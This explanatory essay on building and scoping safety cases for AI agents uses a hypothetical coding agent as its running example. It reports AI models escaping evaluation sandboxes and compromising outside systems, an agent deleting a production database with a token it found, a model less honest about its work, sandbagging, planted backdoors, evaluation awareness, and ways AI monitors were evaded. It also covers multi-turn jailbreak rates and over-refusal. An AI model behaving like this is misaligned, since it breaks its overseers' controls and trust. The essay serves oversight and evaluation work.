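| Internal deployment | Potentially the internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls built around the model, and monitoring |
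| External deployment | Varies with the product, and can include a user's own computer | Increasingly alignment and controls built around the model |

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes what staff can connect a model to. During research, OpenAI relies on containment because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. When employees start using the model for practical work, they give it access to many of the things containment had kept from it. The argument that supported the research stage then no longer applies, and OpenAI needs new evidence that the model behaves well when it has the chance to misbehave. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, which is the right point for one.

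This is OpenAI's account of its own practice, and outsiders have only begun to examine it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose initial work is on training and internal use. thezvi welcomed this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but objected that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, has published the four claims it will assess, which are good examples of narrow scope. One is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Even if Apollo confirms this claim, it covers only internal use and only the past.

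When a developer cites a framework, readers also have to check which settings it covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A statement that a model complies with either framework may therefore not cover the months before its release.

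Sometimes a developer's clear description of the setting is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*).

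"The agent runs in an isolated environment" is a claim about the setting, and it needs evidence. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environments. Even so, IT之家 reported that on September 20 a model in training obtained limited internet access despite the network isolation, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Any safety argument that took the isolation for granted would have failed when the isolation did.

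The July incident also happened during an evaluation. A safety case limited to training runs or to deployment would not have covered it. Developers should list testing as a separate setting, especially if they remove safeguards for the tests.

The coding agent's maker has to compare its test conditions with the conditions in which customers will use the agent. It may have tested the agent on hour-long jobs, using copies of projects and no access to a live database. A customer might leave the agent running over a weekend. OpenAI found that persistence gave its own long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. So the maker should either test the agent on weekend-long jobs or limit the claim to short ones.

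### Why a claim expires

An inability argument is the clearest example of a claim that goes out of date, because better prompts, better tools or further training can give the model an ability it lacked in the tests.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at a task an attacker would need it to perform, and the developer has decided that the inability argument no longer holds at 20%. The success rate will reach 20% after about 13 months if these improvements double it every four months, and in less than seven months if they double it every two. The developer rarely knows in advance how fast the success rate will rise, so it should choose an expiry date that is early enough even if progress is faster than expected.

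*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes rules about when and how often to repeat evaluations among the elements common to companies' safety policies. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. With the faster rate in the example, a review at six months would find the success rate at 16%, just in time, but with a slightly faster rate the review would come too late.

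Claims that don't rest on inability can expire too, because a newer model may behave worse than the one before it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. According to thezvi, citing press reports, the newer model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without asking the user for permission. A customer who had assumed that a claim about GPT-6 Astra would carry over to the next version would have been wrong about behaviour that is important in an agent.

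A calendar date is therefore not enough, and the claim also needs triggers, meaning events that end it or suspend it early. Four kinds matter most:

- **New tools or connections.** The model may be unchanged, but it can now do more. Blockport reports that OpenAI must revise a safety report if new integrations increase the risk.
- **Further training or a new model.** Old test results describe a model that is no longer in use.
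- **New users or uses.** An agent that professional engineers can supervise may be unsafe for a shop owner who can't read code. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.
- **An incident or a new finding.** Either can show that an assumption was false all along.

A finding can change the scope of a safety requirement within days. OpenAI had a rule that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The rule applied to training and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then still in development, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the rule to every use of Astra that involved tools (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts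 major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). The old scope became inadequate because of what OpenAI had learned about Astra, and the model itself didn't have to change.

After an incident, someone has to decide when the claim can apply again. OpenAI's September guidelines call for a plan to pause all related training runs immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case (卜). In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies recommend that operators define each agent's intended security boundaries and range of actions, and that they check that monitoring, shutdown and containment measures work before restarting any agents (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The equivalent for an assurance claim is to suspend it until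 the maker has found the cause and repeated the tests that the incident calls into question.

### Safety cases that update with live evidence

Somebody has to notice that a trigger has occurred and work out which parts of a long argument it affects. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed that software do some of this work. They borrowed the approach from self-driving cars and demonstrated it on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities.

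The developer writes the argument in a form a computer can check, with links from each claim to its evidence and to the parts of the system it depends on. The developer also chooses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. When an indicator crosses its threshold or a part of the system changes, software identifies the claims that may no longer hold. People then revise the argument or restrict the system.

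Suppose the maker of the coding agent adds a tool for sending email. The maker's claim about injected instructions depends on a rule that forbids connections to unapproved servers. The customer's mail server is approved, so an attacker could now have the agent email the passwords out without breaking the rule. If the argument is linked to the inventory, the software will flag the claim when the tool is added, before the update reaches any customer. In a conventional document, the sentence about unapproved servers would remain true, and a reader might not notice that it was no longer enough to support the claim.

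Such a system can only check the links and measurements that someone thought to include. Cârlan and colleagues also leave aside whether the original argument was correct, and updating the data does not fix a flawed argument.

More seriously, constant updating can hide a failed claim. Suppose the maker states in January that the permission checker blocks at least 99% of the attacks in its weekly test. In March the figure falls to 96%, and the maker changes the claim to "at least 95%". A customer who looks in April finds a current claim supported by evidence, but no sign that the claim it relied on when it bought the agent was false for several weeks. If the maker does this repeatedly, it can lower the standard a long way without ever appearing to miss it.

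Defenders of updating can reply that the maker can update the evidence without also weakening the claim. The maker can add new test results automatically. But if the results contradict the claim, the maker should record that it failed, with the date, and tell the customers who relied on it. Any weaker claim should be a new version with its own approval, preferably from someone who isn't responsible for sales. Defenders of updating can add that a fixed document hides failure even better, because nobody is measuring anything and the 96% would never have come to light.

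That reply is convincing only if the developer can't change past versions without anyone noticing. People learned of Anthropic's change to the footnote on insiders because the company publishes a change log. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do, and a developer could store the versions of its safety case in the same way. Without such a record, customers would be better off with a fixed document that expires early.

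### Conditions and triggers for the coding agent

The maker can now write down the limits of its claim about the three covered pathways. The numbers are invented, and the maker would have to justify each one.

The claim holds only under these conditions:

- **System:** one numbered release of the agent, with a fixed version of the model, the tools in the published inventory and no memory between sessions.
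- **Permission rules:** the rules as supplied. A customer may forbid more but may not permit more.
- **People:** the claim doesn't count on the engineer to catch anything.
- **Setting:** software projects at firms that employ engineers, on computers that can reach only approved servers, in jobs of up to four hours.
- **Credentials:** the agent has access to the project's code store and to nothing else.
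- **Period:** six months from the date of the last full test.

These events end or suspend it before the six months are over:

- **The maker adds a tool, a connection or memory.** The claim ends for the new release until the maker has reviewed all three pathways.
- **The supplier replaces the model or trains it further.** The claim ends until the maker has repeated the tests.
- **A customer permits more or gives the agent another password.** The claim ends for that customer only.
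- **The maker starts selling to a new kind of user.** The existing claim doesn't extend to them.
- **Anyone finds a way past the permission checker.** The maker suspends the claim for every customer on the same day, even if nobody has used the method.
- **The agent runs a forbidden command at any customer.** The maker suspends the claim until it knows the cause. This applies even if the damage is far below $100,000, because the next forbidden command could be the one that wipes a database.

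## Testing whether the evidence can detect the risk

The maker of the coding agent has chosen to cover three of the eight pathways on its list, under stated conditions. Suppose it runs its first tests and nothing goes wrong. How much that supports the claim depends on what the tests would have shown if something had been wrong. For example, the maker might search its command log for stolen passwords and find none. But the log doesn't record what the agent writes into files. The search would find nothing even if the agent had copied a password into a text file, so the maker has learned nothing about that kind of theft.

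Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations as experiments and asking what each one actually measured and which claims that measurement supports.

### What a clean result is worth

The sensitivity of a check is the probability that it raises an alarm when the risk is present. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises one when the risk is absent.

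Imagine 1,000 coding agents, of which 100 have a certain dangerous flaw. Before any testing, the chance that a given agent has the flaw is 10%. Every maker runs the same check, which has a false alarm rate of 5%, so 855 of the 900 sound agents pass. The number of flawed agents that also pass depends on the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Flawed agents that pass | Sound agents that pass | Chance that an agent that passed has the flaw |
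|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

In the last row, the check raises an alarm equally often with and without the flaw, so passing it leaves the chance of a flaw unchanged at 10%. The search of the command log was this kind of check.

Bayes' rule gives the same figures for any starting point. If p is the chance of the flaw before the test, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, the chance of the flaw after a clean result is

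p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all agents that are flawed and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. A clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − s)/(1 − f). At 95% sensitivity that factor is 1/19, and at 50% it is only about half.

The false alarm rate has little effect on how reliable a clean result is. If it rose from 5% to 20% in the first row, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would rise from 0.6% to 0.7%. A maker that wants to rely on clean results should therefore accept quite a few false alarms in return for higher sensitivity, unless there are so many that its staff stop investigating them.

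The 10% starting chance of a flaw matters more, but usually nobody knows the real figure, so a reader can try several values. If the chance starts at 50%, a clean result from a test with 50% sensitivity still leaves it at 34%.

Running a weak check twice may not help either. Two clean results at 50% sensitivity would lower a 10% chance of a flaw to about 3%, but only if the second run had an independent chance of finding it. A check that never searches the folder containing the flaw will miss it every time.

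### Rare failures

When failures happen in only a small fraction of runs, even a test that would recognise every failure can easily record none. Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent. The probability that n runs are all clean is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs. For small p, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n runs would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

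Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10% takes 29 trials with no failures, according to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for basing deployment decisions on evidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

An agent with 3,000 clean runs could still have a failure rate of 0.1%. If customers use it a million times a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. The agent might never fail, but the maker can't tell from 3,000 runs. To show that it fails at most once a day, the maker would need about three million clean runs.

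Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. Aircraft engineers aim for rates as low as one failure per billion flight hours, and three billion hours of testing without a failure would take over 340,000 years on one machine.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues offer a partial way around the limit for language models. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even when the probability is tiny, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities to a much larger number of prompts. They report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. In the example, that would be enough to go from 3,000 runs to three million. The forecasts still assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones.

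The 3/n bound rests on the same assumption and also requires independent trials. If the maker's 3,000 runs were 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, the maker learns little more about new tasks than it would from 30 runs. If the runs used ordinary tasks, the maker can't use them to bound the failure rate under attack, because an attacker picks inputs the maker didn't test.

The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. In the maker's test of 10,000 ordinary tasks, no command damaged a live system, which bounds that failure at 0.03% of tasks. But the model proposed only 20 commands that would have changed live systems, so the test exercised the permission checker only 20 times. Twenty clean trials are compatible with a checker that misses 14% of such commands. Both bounds are correct, but the first holds only for customers whose agents propose dangerous commands as rarely as the agent did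 in the test. For other customers, the maker needs to know how often the checker misses dangerous commands. It could find out with less work by sending 299 different dangerous commands straight to the checker than by running another 140,000 ordinary tasks until the model proposed that many.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted faults

Sending dangerous commands to the checker is an example of a planted fault, a problem the tester creates on purpose to see whether the check finds it. Ideally, the tester doesn't warn the people who run the check.

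Small numbers limit this method too. If a check finds 18 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of its sensitivity is 90%, but the maker can say with 95% confidence only that it is above about 72%. By Bayes' rule, a clean result reduces a 10% chance of a flaw to 3.2% if the sensitivity is 72%, compared with 1.2% if it is 90%. Even finding all 20 faults would only show, with the same confidence, that the sensitivity is above about 86%.

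Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a check finds 15 of 20 planted faults and 6 real ones, it probably finds about three quarters of the real faults too, so there were about 8 and about 2 are still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

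Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how other AI models monitor the company's AI agents. Anthropic tested one of these monitors on transcripts of simulated or deliberate misbehaviour. It added long stretches of harmless text to some of the transcripts, measured in tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word).

| Misbehaviour the monitor had to find | Share flagged |
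|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy that a tester from METR devised | about 0% |

The monitor's sensitivity could be anything from 0% to 100% depending on the misbehaviour, so a sensitivity figure is useful only with a description of the faults. Anthropic points out that the fourth row is less like its real setup, where the monitor runs many times during one transcript. It also thinks the model was unlikely to exploit the monitor's weaknesses without being given details of them. That is reasonable for this model, but a person who knew the weaknesses could exploit them.

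People may also never see what a monitor flags. At Anthropic, a second stage discarded 95% of the flags before researchers looked at the rest. When the company mixed five planted transcripts into a day of normal traffic, the second stage passed on four. It also dropped two real incidents that the first stage had flagged, in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. This was probably because the second stage concentrated on the high-risk pathways in the report, which involve misalignment, and the deletions were mistakes. The maker of a coding agent could likewise buy a very good monitor for misalignment and still miss the accidental deletion of a database, which its customers worry about.

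The maker should measure the sensitivity of the whole detection chain, meaning the share of bad sessions that reach a person. If a monitor reads 80% of sessions and flags 90% of the bad ones it reads, and a filter passes 80% of those flags to a person, the overall sensitivity is about 58%.

### Whether alignment evaluations would find a misaligned model

A capability test only has to establish what a model can do, while an alignment evaluation has to establish what it will do when it has the opportunity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the second task as a significantly harder scientific problem and alignment evaluations as still nascent.

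Anthropic was "moderately confident" that its assessment would have caught Mythos Preview if the model had been coherently misaligned, meaning that it pursued a consistent set of bad aims in most of what it did. The main reason was that the model seemed bad at keeping secrets. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a password to keep secret, and another AI system tried to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model could reliably keep the password. In other tests, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it rarely succeeded. This is an inability argument about deception, and like other such arguments, it may not hold for a later model.

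Anthropic cautions that the tests did not closely match the pathways it was worried about, and that having the secret in the prompt may have made it harder for the model to keep. It also couldn't rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose. For misalignment that appears only in rare situations, Anthropic relied less on the assessment and more on monitoring its own staff's use of the model.

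Anthropic also tested its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. In one exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine the company, and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. In another, the automated auditor alone identified 7 of 10 models instructed to behave oddly. But in the most recent exercise, the audit missed the model, which Anthropic had trained to put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit never created those conditions.

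Anthropic considers this consistent with its position, since it never claimed that the audit would find behaviour that didn't occur during the audit or in early internal use. It adds that its monitoring detected the bad behaviour when it did occur. But a customer might use the model in ways that Anthropic's staff did not, and would get little reassurance from an audit that can't detect behaviour triggered only by those uses. Anthropic also extensively optimised a planted model to hide its bad trait in only one of its major exercises, so the audit's successes probably overstate how well it would do against a model that was good at hiding.

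Anthropic's report also argues that monitoring would work because a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance. To support this, it considers a model that attacks at random, at whatever rate makes exactly one attack most likely. With many opportunities, the chance of either no attack or at least two is about 63%. But 37 of those 63 percentage points come from cases with no attack. Among the cases with at least one attack, the model attacks again only about 42% of the time. The conclusion could still be right, because a model might attack more often, but this calculation doesn't support it.

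A more general difficulty is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. If a misaligned model always recognises tests and behaves well in them, the evaluation will flag misaligned and aligned models equally often. A clean result then gives no evidence about whether the model is aligned, as in the last row of the Bayes' rule table. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

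In April, Anthropic had two main defences against the risk that the model might behave well only when it recognised a test. Its staff were using the model for real work, which the model had no reason to think was a test. The company also reran some tests with the model's internal signals associated with evaluation awareness suppressed. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its tendencies to deceive or seek power changed little. Anthropic had no direct evidence that this method would expose a model that misbehaved only in realistic situations.

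Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often "metagamed", or reasoned about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. If that holds more widely, such a test is better evidence for "this model is safer than the last one" than for "this model ignores fewer than 1% of warnings".

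Evaluators still see some value in the results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to ensure that results tell us much outside the tested settings. But he also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Short testing periods also limit what evaluators can find. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. A report that finds no problems after four days deserves less weight than one that finds none after 20, so a claim that cites such a report should give the number of days.

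An alignment assessment that finds no misbehavior is therefore moderate evidence that the model does not misbehave in most of what it does, but weak evidence against misbehavior that is rare or that occurs only when the model is confident nobody is testing it.

### Single prompts and refusal rates

Ordinary safety tests can also miss the risk they are supposed to measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which gives recommendations based on the company's own experience, acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" only means that it scored better on tests somebody built.

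One common kind of test that draws particular criticism measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on such a test but might leave a person in crisis without support. The test flags answers, so it misses harm caused by refusals. Anthropic recommends also counting how often the model refuses harmless requests.

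Whether the evidence can detect the risk is a problem of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, recommends defining the phenomenon first and then measuring only that. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that small design choices, such as using multiple-choice or open-ended questions, can also change the results.

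The other kind of test judges a model by its response to a single prompt, but a real user can send more prompts. Anthropic's example is a romance scammer who gradually presents the scam as help for a recently widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but the conversation as a whole suggests a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and adapt to each reply. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

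Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with both single prompts and adaptive conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Single prompts got past Anthropic's models in a low single-digit percentage of attempts, and adaptive conversations did so in 11% to 16%. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from about 18% to 73%.

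Some of that difference may come from having more attempts. Cisco made nearly 7,000 attacks in about 1,400 conversations, or roughly five per conversation. If five independent attempts each have a 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 14% of conversations, about what Cisco found for Anthropic's models. For Gemini 3 Pro the same calculation gives 63%, so adapting to the replies probably also made the attacks more effective. A test with single prompts doesn't measure either of these advantages to an attacker.

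Not every model failed more often in longer tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of any model in conversations, at about 8%. A company that used single-prompt scores to choose the safest model could have missed the one that failed least in conversations.

Companies often use an AI model to grade thousands of replies, and this grader can also miss harmful ones. According to Kumari, Anthropic cautions that such a grader may rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. If the tested model gives a harmful answer in 80% of the conversations where it could, and the grader recognises half of those answers, the test detects the problem in only 40% of the conversations. Anthropic recommends comparing the grader's verdicts with those of human experts, which is another way to measure sensitivity.

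### From a control that exists to one that works

So far the question has been whether a test would find a problem. The same question applies to controls, since a filter or permission check can exist for years without anyone finding out whether it stops anything. Srivastava proposes a ladder with four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

- **L0, Present.** The control exists, and someone has recorded it.
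- **L1, Designed.** Someone has reviewed the design. The control works outside the model's own judgement, the model has no way around it, and if it breaks, it fails safely.
- **L2, Observed.** Someone has measured how well the control works under stated, realistic challenges, and the result meets a threshold set in advance. The lower confidence bound counts for a success rate and the upper one for a failure rate.
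- **L3, Verified.** An independent party has verified that evidence.

A control that has been measured but misses its threshold stays at L1. A team that tests its own control can't get it above L2. When the possible harm is severe or irreversible, Srivastava wants at least L2 before anyone relies on the control, and expects L3.

An instruction to the model doesn't satisfy L1. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites public reports about a coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database and backups. The agent reportedly had instructions not to touch production, but it found an access token with broad permissions and used it, and no technical control stopped it. This closely resembles the borrowed-password pathway, and it is a good reason to rely on the permission checker for the coding agent instead of a prompt instruction.

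The permission checker isn't automatically at L1 either. Suppose it examines each command before the agent runs it, and the rules allow the agent to write and run scripts inside the project. The agent could put a forbidden command in a script called "cleanup" and then ask to run "cleanup". The checker would approve the request because the rules permit running project scripts. A design review should find this flaw before anyone spends money measuring how many commands the checker blocks.

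For L2, the maker can run the same tests with the control switched off and on. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 tests without the control and 1 of 80 with it. From the raw rates, 30% and 1.25%, the control appears to prevent 96% of the harm. After allowing for chance in both rates, Srivastava credits it with preventing only 59%. Suppliers have an incentive to advertise the higher figure, so the threshold and the method of calculation should be fixed before the test.

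Human approval can be tested the same way. Srivastava doesn't count a human reviewer as a control until someone has measured how many planted errors the reviewer catches at a realistic workload. If the reviewer can't block or reverse an action, approval doesn't count. A customer of the coding agent could plant 20 harmful changes among a month's merges and see how many its engineer stops. The customer should tell the engineer beforehand that such tests happen, and remove any planted change that gets through.

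L3 depends on who verifies. For the highest level of independence, Srivastava requires an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR staff have begun to receive employee-like access and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its free access to AI companies' products gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Its work is still much more independent than a company's own tests, and METR's tester found the strategy that Anthropic's monitor missed almost every time.

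Srivastava's ladder is one researcher's proposal, and Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has shown that it improves decisions. Its rules also can't make up for a poor test, since a control could reach L3 with 3,000 carefully verified but easy challenges.

### Checks and pathways for the coding agent

The maker can now rate whether each check it has, or could buy, would detect each of the eight pathways on its list. "Yes" means the check would probably raise an alarm if the pathway were open. "Partly" means it would detect only some versions of the problem, and "no" means it would show no problem whether or not the pathway were open.

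| Pathway | Static analysis and proof | 10,000 ordinary tasks | Dangerous commands sent to the checker | Hired attackers | Escalating requests | Flaws planted in merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Mistake in production | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Borrowed password | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Deleted safety tests | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
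| Malicious request | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Insecure code | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Unintended goal | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fading attention | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |

The maker's original announcement relied entirely on the first column. That column has no "yes" because the proof covers only whether the checker applies its rules, not whether the rules are good enough.

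For mistakes in production, the maker can set a numerical threshold in advance, such as the checker missing at most 1% of dangerous commands, and then test the checker on 300 varied ones. If the checker blocks them all, it meets the threshold and reaches L2 for that pathway. If it misses one, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 1.6%, and the maker has to fix the checker and start again with new commands.

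Injected instructions and borrowed passwords need a different kind of statement, because the 3/n bound doesn't hold under attack. Srivastava concludes that results about misuse hold only for the effort and version tested. Suppose the hired attackers discover the script trick on their second day. The maker changes the checker so that it also controls what scripts do, and two new attackers then spend ten working days each without getting past it. The maker can report that result, along with the attackers' experience and access, but can't turn it into a percentage.

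Nothing in the table is a good check for unintended goals, but the maker could build one fairly easily. It could give the agent a hundred projects in which a test fails because of a bug the agent can't fix. An honest agent would report that the test still fails, while one that has learned only to make tests pass might rewrite the test and report success. The maker would detect this by comparing the agent's report with the files. If the agent were honest all hundred times, the maker could say that it cheats in less than about 3% of such cases, provided that it didn't recognise that it was being evaluated.

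## What checks on code show about a whole AI system

The maker first called its coding agent safe because the agent's code passes static analysis and the maker has formally verified its permission checker. Neither check would reliably detect any of the eight pathways on the maker's list. Both still establish something, and a customer needs to know what that is before deciding how much weight to give them.

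### Tests, static analysis and proof

Suppose the permission checker should let the agent delete a file only if the file is in the folder `/project`. A programmer writes a function that permits the deletion if the file's path begins with `/project`. The function has a bug, because it also permits the agent to delete `/project-backup/orders.db`, which is in a different folder.

A test runs the program on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If the programmer tries `/project/notes.txt` and `/payroll/march.csv`, the function gives the right answer both times, so the tests miss the bug. Fuzzing, which automatically tests a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, would probably try a path like the backup folder's eventually. But a fuzzer usually reports only crashes and corrupted memory, and permitting the wrong deletion causes neither.

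A static analyser looks for patterns in the code that indicate a fault, such as reading past the end of a list. The function contains no such pattern, and the analyser has no information about which folders are off limits. Some analysers can rule out a whole class of fault. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, gives the example of Rust's borrow checker, which guarantees that a program written in safe Rust will not produce memory errors. Many others only recognise suspicious code and can miss faults of the kind they look for.

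A proof covers every input. The specification might be that the function permits a deletion only if the path begins with `/project/`, with a slash at the end. A proof that the faulty function meets this specification would fail, because the function also permits deletions in the backup folder. Once the programmer adds the slash, the proof succeeds.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
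|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gave the right result for these inputs | Any other input |
| Static analysis | The analyser found none of the fault patterns it looks for | Other kinds of fault, and with many analysers some of the same kind |
| Proof | The program meets its specification for every input, if the trusted computing base is correct | The specification, the trusted computing base, and everything outside the proved code |

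### Where a proof stops

The corrected function is still unsafe. The path `/project/../payroll/march.csv` begins with `/project/`, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to the payroll. The function permits the deletion, as the specification allows. A proof that the function meets its specification can't reveal that the specification doesn't match what the programmer intended.

Galois argues that for most systems nobody can write a precise and coherent specification. The company spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format. PDF readers try to repair malformed documents, each in a slightly different way, so the same file can mean different things in different programs. The resulting specification neither matched real readers nor described what Galois thought readers should do. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the minimal cores of some operating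 systems) are easier to specify, which is why most of the success stories involve them. A permission checker is probably closer to these than to a PDF reader, since its rules are already precise, unlike a rule such as "Don't delete anything the customer needs".

Even with the right specification, the proof covers only the verified part of the software. If one of the agent's tools deletes files without calling the permission checker, a perfect checker won't prevent the deletion.

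The customer's computer also doesn't run the source code directly. A compiler translates it into machine code, a runtime manages memory and files while the program runs, and a chip carries out the instructions. The proof assumes that all three work correctly.

Finally, the program's information about the world may be wrong. Suppose the checker forbids commands on every server in a list of live systems. The customer then puts a test server into live use and forgets to update the list. The checker will still let the agent wipe that server's database, even though the specification, the code and the computer have no faults.

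### The verified compression library

In 2026, AI agents can write code much faster than people can review it, which has revived interest in proving code correct. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line compiler that Anthropic built in two weeks with parallel AI agents and that nobody had proved correct. Leonardo de Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a programming language for writing both programs and proofs about them. A small program called the kernel checks the proofs.

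One of the best-known attempts to combine the two is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems says that for every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2^30 bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level l,

decompress(compress(d, l)) = d

Compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. Testing could never establish this for every input, because there are more than 10^240 different sequences of just 100 bytes.

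The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger gave a Claude agent a copy of the code without its theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it knew the code was verified. The copy also left out the optional links to the original zlib, so any fault in the library would be in the Lean code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, and they ran the program 105,823,818 times. It also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

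They found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but did find two bugs, both of which a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger.

The first is a denial of service, meaning that an attacker can make the program stop working. A ZIP file records the size of each item it contains. The lean-zip archive parser, which reads these sizes, didn't compare them with the size of the file. If a tiny file listed an item as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. An ordinary unzip program checks the size first.

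The other bug is a heap overflow in Lean's runtime. In a heap overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, 24 of them for its own records. If the file gives n as 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum is too large to store and wraps around to 23, like a car's mileage counter passing its maximum. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but allows up to 2^64 − 1 bytes to be read into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug, and a ZIP file could trigger it because of the parser's missing check.

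The round-trip theorem is still true, but it starts with data already in memory and covers decompressing only what lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker's archive comes from somewhere else. The archive parser had no theorems, and the runtime was C++ code that every Lean proof assumes to be correct. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that lean-zip makes files smaller, since a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. The project has other proofs about the compression format, but a reader who saw only this theorem wouldn't know that.

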